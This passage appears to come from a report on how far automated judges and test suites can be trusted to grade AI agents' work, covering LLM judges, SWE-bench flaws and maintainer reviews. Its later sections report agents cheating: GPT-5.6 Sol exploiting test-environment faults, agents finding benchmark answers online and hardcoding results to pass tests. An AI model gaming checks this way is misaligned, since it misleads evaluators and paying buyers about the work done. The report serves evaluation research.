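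*Agent-R²* (2026) tests how much the choice of judge matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash each graded two models' work on all 220 tasks three times. The score for a single task typically changed by about 3 points between repeats, but the average change was over 5 points, so some scores must have changed much more. These changes nearly cancelled out across all the tasks, and no model's overall score varied by more than 0.7 points. The two judges' scores for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.93.

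That correlation is good enough to rank two models. It is less reassuring for a provider whose single report scores 79 against a pass mark of 80, because a repeat scoring could easily pass it. The correlation also doesn't show that either judge is right, since two judges that both overrate long reports would still agree.

Artificial Analysis originally used one judge model for its ranking. In June 2026, it switched to a rotating panel of three, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. It also set the scale so that the professionals' own work scored about 1,000. A score above 1,000 meant that the judge models generally preferred a model's work to the professionals', which is a weaker claim than OpenAI's expert comparisons can support. On the later v2.1 scale, which uses a different reference point, the top three models score 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, each with an interval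 of about ±26 points. These intervals account for chance in the comparisons but not for differences between the judges' preferences and those of professionals.

### What a pass is worth

A buyer who has just received a passing verdict needs to know how likely the work is to be good. Agreement figures don't answer that. The answer depends on the base rate b (the share of outputs that are good before anyone evaluates them), the share a of good outputs that the evaluator passes, and its false acceptance rate f:

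share of passes that are good = ba / (ba + (1 − b)f)

Take an evaluator that passes 90% of good reports and 30% of bad ones, and give it 100 reports from a strong group of providers and 100 from a weak group:

| | Strong group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 60 | 20 |
| Good reports that pass | 54 | 18 |
| Bad reports that pass | 12 | 24 |
| Share of passes that are good | 54 / 66 = 82% | 18 / 42 = 43% |

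The evaluator has the same error rates for both groups, yet a pass it gives to work from the weak group is more likely to be wrong than right. For 82% of the weak group's passes to be correct, the evaluator's false acceptance rate would have to fall from 30% to 5%.

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. In the weak group, the evaluator gives the correct verdict on 74 reports, passing 18 good ones and rejecting 56 bad ones. An evaluator that rejected every report would be useless, yet it would be correct on 80.

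Precision is the share of the work a judge passes that is actually good. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses it to test judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. Because the agents succeeded in 52.8% of the runs, a judge's precision on that set would overstate its precision in a marketplace where only one job in five succeeds.

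### False acceptance in agent runs

*Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns agents that handle transactions for real customers over several turns of conversation. The automated judge caught only about a fifth of the defects that human reviewers found. Suppose an evaluator similarly missed four out of five bad reports and still passed 90% of good ones. In the strong group, 54 good reports and 32 bad ones would pass. A report that passed would then have a 63% chance of being good, compared with 60% before evaluation.

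Other judges do much better, and how they examine a run seems to matter. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, compared judges with people on 128 runs. A judge that considered each run as a whole disagreed with the human graders on 148 individual criteria, and was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. Another judge, which assessed the steps in parallel, was too lenient on 188. Its average score was 0.83, while the human average was 0.70. If those scores are the share of criteria met, people rejected 30% of the criteria and the second judge wrongly accepted at least 13% of the total, a false acceptance rate of at least 43%.

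Agreement also differs between kinds of work. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a human reviewer and a model each looked for made-up information in runs by teams of industrial agents. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared labels for the errors agents make on reasoning problems.

| Work judged | Sample | Judge and people | People with one another |
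|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval results | 208 tasks | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| AI-written research reports | 10 pairs, 50 human judgements | 68% | 58% |
| Industrial agent runs | 224 runs | 60% and 65% in two groups | One reviewer per run |
| Errors in reasoning runs | 347 labelling decisions from 42 runs | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The rows aren't a ranking of fields, because each study measured something different. For the research reports, the judge seems to agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, but with only ten pairs, the judge's agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The figures in the last row are high largely because the errors rarely occur, and two labellers who mark nearly every error as absent will usually agree. Over the full *AlphaDiana* comparison, agreement was 88.0%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect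 agreement. Those two figures imply that labellers guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 74% of the time.

In business subjects, the judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) was too lenient, giving scores 6.4 percentage points higher on average than the human graders did. This makes little difference when comparing two providers, but if the pass mark for payment is 80, a provider could be paid for a report that deserves 75 but gets 81.

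The most relevant result for buyers may come from *BenGER* (2026), which tested a model's grading of answers in German law. The model's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with those of human reviewers, and its average grade was almost the same as theirs. Judged against the grades of the expert who had set the cases, the model could replace a human reviewer for answers written by people, but not for answers written by language models. On whether the legal result was correct, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62. A provider agent's reports are always written by a language model, so an evaluator tested only on human work may well perform worse than its test results suggest.

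### Judges that favour their own work

OpenAI's grader agreed with experts less on work by capable OpenAI models than on work by other companies' models, where its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be the better one. A strong model that compares its work with a weak model's could correctly choose its own every time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to separate bias from correct preference, which made some judges look more biased than they were. A fair test has to look at cases where the judge wrongly prefers its own answer.

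*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favour their own answers even when they score against a detailed rubric. On programming problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own, where anything above 1 indicates bias. Removing the provider's name from a report may therefore not be enough, since the style can reveal it. The bias also grew with answer length on programming and health questions.

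Other tests found little or no bias in judges toward models from their own family. In *iOSWorld*, a Gemini judge passed GPT models' runs about as often as a GPT judge did or more often, and its pass rate was 3 points higher on average. A GPT judge that favored its own family should have had the higher pass rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports only "minimal bias" among three judges of legal work. The bias probably depends on the model and the task, so finding little of it in one kind of work doesn't show that an evaluator is unbiased in others.

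In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the rater is closely related to the model being rated. A Claude model could give Claude too much credit, or too little if it missed work that was never recorded. A constant bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, but if Anthropic changed the rating model in between, part of the rise could come from the new rater. Researchers could check a random sample of the ratings, and another developer's model could rate the same work.

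### Errors that evaluators share

A manufacturer could ask two evaluators and pay only if both approve. If each passes 30% of bad reports and their errors are independent, both will pass 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint false acceptance rate is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

With f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice the 9% at ρ = 0. With ρ = 1, it is 30%, and the second evaluator adds nothing.

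Consider the weak group again, where only 20 of 100 reports are good and a pass from one evaluator is right 43% of the time. The errors on good reports matter here too. If they have the same correlation as the errors on bad ones, the results are:

| | Good reports both pass | Bad reports both pass | Share of joint passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 16.2 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 17.1 | 15.6 | 52% |

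The second evaluator raises the value of a pass by 26 points if its errors are independent, but by only 9 points if they are correlated at 0.5. Even with correlated errors, it rejects a few good reports that the first would have passed.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Kohli's average of 0.39 and the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for newer models would give joint false acceptance rates of 17% and 21% here, though both studies measured errors on all items, not only bad ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate and when they share a developer or basic design. A buyer who chooses the two best models on the market may therefore get a less independent second opinion than expected.

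A different type of judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative from other suppliers. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The study can't establish whether the cause is similar training, instructions that every judge took too literally, or disagreement among the people who set the standard. In the last case, some of the "errors" would be the people's rather than the models'.

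### Whether panels help

Panels protect against the quirks of any one judge, including a preference for models from its own family, but they do much less to raise accuracy. Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel of nine on one set of language problems (71.8% against 72.0%) and clearly better on a second (84.2% against 77.7%). The weaker judges made many of the same mistakes, so their votes mostly diluted the best one's. More sophisticated methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

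Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking all nine against human labels. A buyer without such labels can't know which judge to pick, but can use a panel to avoid picking the worst. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on trusted examples before applying it to new work, because the best method depends on whether nearly all the judges make the same mistakes or a smaller group does. They also found that shared errors can create false confidence in rankings. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the calculation ignored the correlation between judges' errors.

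A buyer who reads "three-judge panel" in an evaluation record would also need to know how the judges were used, because the term can describe different methods. In one of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis draws one of three judges at random to decide each comparison. This spreads family bias across the results but doesn't give any piece of work a second opinion. In its legal test, all three judges grade every criterion and their verdicts are averaged.

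### Better rubrics

The business study suggests that a good rubric isn't enough for accurate grading. Its human graders considered all the automatically generated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the judge that applied them was still too lenient. The graders also disagreed on the criteria. Their own rubrics had about 11 items each, and two graders' rubrics differed by 3.6 items on average.

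How the grader applies the criteria makes a difference. RAND, a US research organisation, tested several automated graders that use rubrics and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points compared with experts. The best did about as well as a small group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Using it on the supplier report would be roughly like asking a capable colleague from another department to check it. The colleague would notice a missing supplier but might not know that a certificate is wrong for food packaging.

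### Human spot checks

A person can check the doubtful cases if there is a way to identify them. Kohli describes an earlier method that sends an item to a human when a single model has low confidence in its answer. A rule that sent a person only the items on which a panel disagreed would miss any error the whole panel shared. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong answer on about 29 of 1,000 items. At least some of the checks therefore have to be random and include reports that every evaluator passed.

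Random checks have another use, because they reveal the evaluator's error rates. *Catching One in Five* argues that a known miss rate should correct the reported quality and not just appear beside it. If p is the share of reports that pass, the corrected share of good work is

b = (p − f) / (a − f)

In the strong group, 66% of the reports passed, and the formula gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60%, which is the true figure. Taking the pass rate at face value would overestimate the providers by 6 points. In the weak group, the pass rate is 42% and the true figure is 20%, so the overestimate would be 22 points.

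The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of a and f. With 100 bad reports in the sample, an observed false acceptance rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The corrected figure for the strong group could then be from 53% to 65%, even if a is known exactly. Experts would have to grade about 250 reports from that group to find 100 bad ones.

On GDPval, an expert's first review of a result took 109 minutes on average, which OpenAI valued at $86. At that rate, 250 reports would take about 450 hours and cost $21,500. No manufacturer would pay this to check one supplier comparison, but an evaluation service that handles 10,000 reports could spread the cost across them, at $2.15 each. Software can reduce the number of human grades needed by combining them with the model's grades, but Kohli cites a proof that this saves at most half of the human grades when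 the judge is no more capable than the model it judges.

On GDPval, experts agreed with one another only 70.8% of the time, so a single expert's verdict is an unreliable standard for close cases, and getting two or three opinions would cost more. The sample also has to resemble the work the evaluator will see later. If the providers switch to a better model, the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and a false acceptance rate measured earlier may be too low. Submitted work can also influence its evaluator, so error rates measured on ordinary reports may be too low once a payment depends on the verdict.

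## SWE-bench and the quality of code that passes its tests

An expert or a language model may judge the same work differently the second time. When a provider agent writes software, the evaluator can instead be a program that runs tests on the code. Anyone who runs the same tests on the same code in the same environment should get the same verdict. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, works this way. Its tasks and tests are public, so researchers have been able to check how often its verdicts are right.

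### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer later resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the developer's fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, and it doesn't see the tests. The scoring then goes as follows:

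1. The software restores the old version of the code and installs it.
2. It adds the tests from the developer's pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If that fails, it tries to repair the patch's formatting, and if the second attempt also fails, the score is 0.
4. It runs the tests and converts their log into a list of passes and failures.
5. It counts the task as resolved only if every required test passes.

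The required tests form two sets. The tests in F failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The tests in P passed both times and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The rule is

resolved ⇔ status(t) = pass for every test t in F ∪ P

A missing test counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. A task has a median of 51 tests of existing behaviour, but only 40% of tasks have two or more tests in F. In the other 60%, only one test checks whether the agent fixed the problem.

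### Tests that reject correct code

The best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. Models failed some tasks because the issue was too vague or the tests too specific. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that passed review. By early 2026, the best score on this set was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

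To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 82, had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct solution that used any other name failed.
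- In 26 tasks, the tests covered extra functionality. One developer had fixed three issues in a single pull request. The agent received the description of one, but the tests checked all three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct code can cause a model to keep failing. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share is at least that high because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Tests that reject most correct solutions are probably rare among those 362 tasks, since o3 regularly solved them. But the audit would have missed tests that were too easy, because a model has no trouble passing them.

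A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the developer's original fix. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't explicitly call for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's later release notes. A higher score on tasks like these may reflect better recall instead of better programming.

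### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI's coding agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

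Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lax. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents considered it the main flaw in 4.1%. The other broken tasks had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading.

The 80.3% pass rate looks oddly high next to these figures. By the engineers' count, about 180 tasks had a flaw other than lax tests. A model that failed all 180 could score at most 75.4%, so the best model must have passed at least 36 of them. It may have guessed unstated requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may have had access to the original fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' own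 histories.

OpenAI is not a neutral auditor. It created SWE-bench Verified, its models compete on both benchmarks, and a developer benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. But it reported that its own models had seen some of the answers, and it retracted its advice. The engineers also called more tasks broken than OpenAI's agents did, so the agents don't seem to have exaggerated. An outside group could settle most of the remaining doubt by reviewing a random sample of tasks, including those that models usually pass.

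### Tests that accept faulty code

A patch can pass the tests without being correct. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening these benchmarks, distinguishes two weaknesses in the tests. Some tests never run the code the patch affects. Others run it but check its behaviour too superficially to detect mistakes.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change the function `escape()`. Another function, `urlize()`, relies on the output of `escape()` when it processes web addresses, so a complete solution has to update both. The developer's tests check only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that leaves `urlize()` out of date still passes.

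To estimate how common this is, researchers have run additional tests on patches that had already passed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such work, reports results from PatchDiff, which examined 877 passing patches by three systems on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only some of each project's tests, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed when the PatchDiff researchers ran all the available ones. The researchers also generated new tests that compare a patch's behaviour with that of the developer's fix. These flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the developers' other tests.

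A patch that behaves differently from the developer's fix isn't always wrong, since the issue may allow either behaviour. The researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mainly because nobody had written down exactly what the software should do. The share of faulty patches in this sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

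The verdict can also be wrong when the tests are correct. SWE-bench reads test results from a text log, and another project, UTBoost, found errors in the program that does this. Correcting them changed the verdict on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, and 79 in SWE-bench Verified.

Newer methods check the tests themselves. *SWE-ABS* generates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects correct and incorrect patches for the same issue and measures how well a set of tests separates them. This is similar to the NorthCUA team's use of prepared outcomes for its checking scripts. The method requires someone to first establish which patches are correct, and the 51 undecided cases suggest that this will often be difficult.

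### Maintainers' verdicts on passing code

Software maintainers want more from a contribution than correct behaviour. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with a review of the whole pull request. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

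METR's staff then reviewed 15 pull requests, one per task, and found none that the projects could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests:

| Problem | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
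| Other weaknesses, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working main function, but hardly with anything else in the table. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took. A client who paid in full when the tests passed would therefore receive only about two thirds of the work. These are rough estimates from four cases, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects.

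METR (2026) published a larger study in March that addressed this last weakness. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five models and 47 human-written fixes that their projects had merged years before, without being told which came from an AI. The researchers asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so they evidently disagree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions, about what is good enough.

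METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the test-based scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

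The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the software, or failure to solve the issue. The mix of reasons changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches failed on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models. The test scores alone do not show most of this.

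These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. They also had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after review. METR says better instructions might fix many of the problems, so the study is much better evidence of what a passing test means than of what the models can do.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected correct patches, as OpenAI had. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a rejected patch for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tasks whose tests would reject some correct solutions. METR counted the rejected patches that were correct, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. METR's sample wasn't random, and with only 27 issues, the true rate of wrongly rejected patches could be as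 high as 19%.

Code that a maintainer has approved may still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. At the time of merging, the changes that would need a fix looked almost the same as the others, so a more careful reviewer might not have caught them.

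### How the run changes the score

Tests examine the finished code, so an agent can pass them either by solving the problem or by exploiting a weakness in the test setup. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the measurement used over 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a full day of human work.

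METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
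|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Every row uses the same runs, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each way of treating the runs in which the model cheated rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures implies that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, although it may have cheated because that was easier. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out is safe only if the remaining tasks are similar, and here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

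METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The choice of evaluator can matter as much as the treatment of cheating. In METR's March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

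METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A final result that looks identical after an honest run and a dishonest one fails Zhu and Chang's test of sufficient evidence for any claim about how the agent worked. An evaluator who wants to establish that has to read the execution record. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this on a large scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, at a cost of about $40,000. A tool based on language models then searched 1,634 of the logs, from three of the benchmarks, for particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers found both undeserved successes and undeserved failures:

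- In eight cases on a benchmark of web research, the agent found the benchmark's answers online. On two others, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.
- In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle it wasn't responsible for, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.
- On two benchmarks, more than 60% of the failed answers broke an explicit instruction.

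Failures with the same score can also do very different amounts of harm. A web agent that gives no answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card number while working on the task. In simulated flight bookings, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card. A buyer of such a service would care much more about such mistakes than about a few points of accuracy.

The official agent software for one customer-service benchmark contained examples taken from the benchmark's own tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results. Repeating the runs with the same software would have reproduced the leak.

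The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which measures how often the tool raises a false alarm. This check can't reveal cases the tool missed, so the eight cases are a minimum. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), some of whom belong to the first group, argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that every agent evaluation should include log inspection. They expect more capable agents to keep finding unanticipated shortcuts, although better tests could prevent many of the problems. In their case study of an airline benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often agents succeed in all five attempts. Log inspection can therefore lead to a higher score as well as a lower one, provided that the log is complete.

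### What a repeatable verdict adds

If the verdict comes from a fixed program, the buyer doesn't have to trust the evaluator's operator. The evaluation record can list hashes of the patch, the original code, the tests, the environment and the program that reads the log, and anyone with those files can run the evaluation again. The record has to include the environment because some tests fail on one operating system or Python version and pass on another, as OpenAI found in the original SWE-bench.

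A buyer who reruns every evaluation will catch nearly every misreported result, so a stake slightly larger than the bribe is enough to deter a dishonest evaluator. Mistakes are also easier to correct. After UTBoost repaired the log reader, it could recompute old verdicts from the same patches. When a language model is the judge, this kind of correction is possible only while the old model is still available.

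Rerunning the tests doesn't make the verdict more accurate, however. If a language model's errors are partly random, averaging several of its scores for a report removes some of them, but a test that requires the name `get_annotation` will reject the same correct patch every time. Rerunning the tests also doesn't show how the agent arrived at its patch.

Publishing the test files lets others repeat a verdict, but it also helps providers cheat. SWE-bench withholds its tests from the agent during a task, but they have been public for years, and models have learned some of the answers. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, which only the people who hold them can check. For a single paid job, the evaluator's operator could publish a hash of the tests before the work starts and release the tests after the verdict. The buyer could then rerun the tests and confirm that they hadn't changed,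 but the operator would need to write new ones for the next job.
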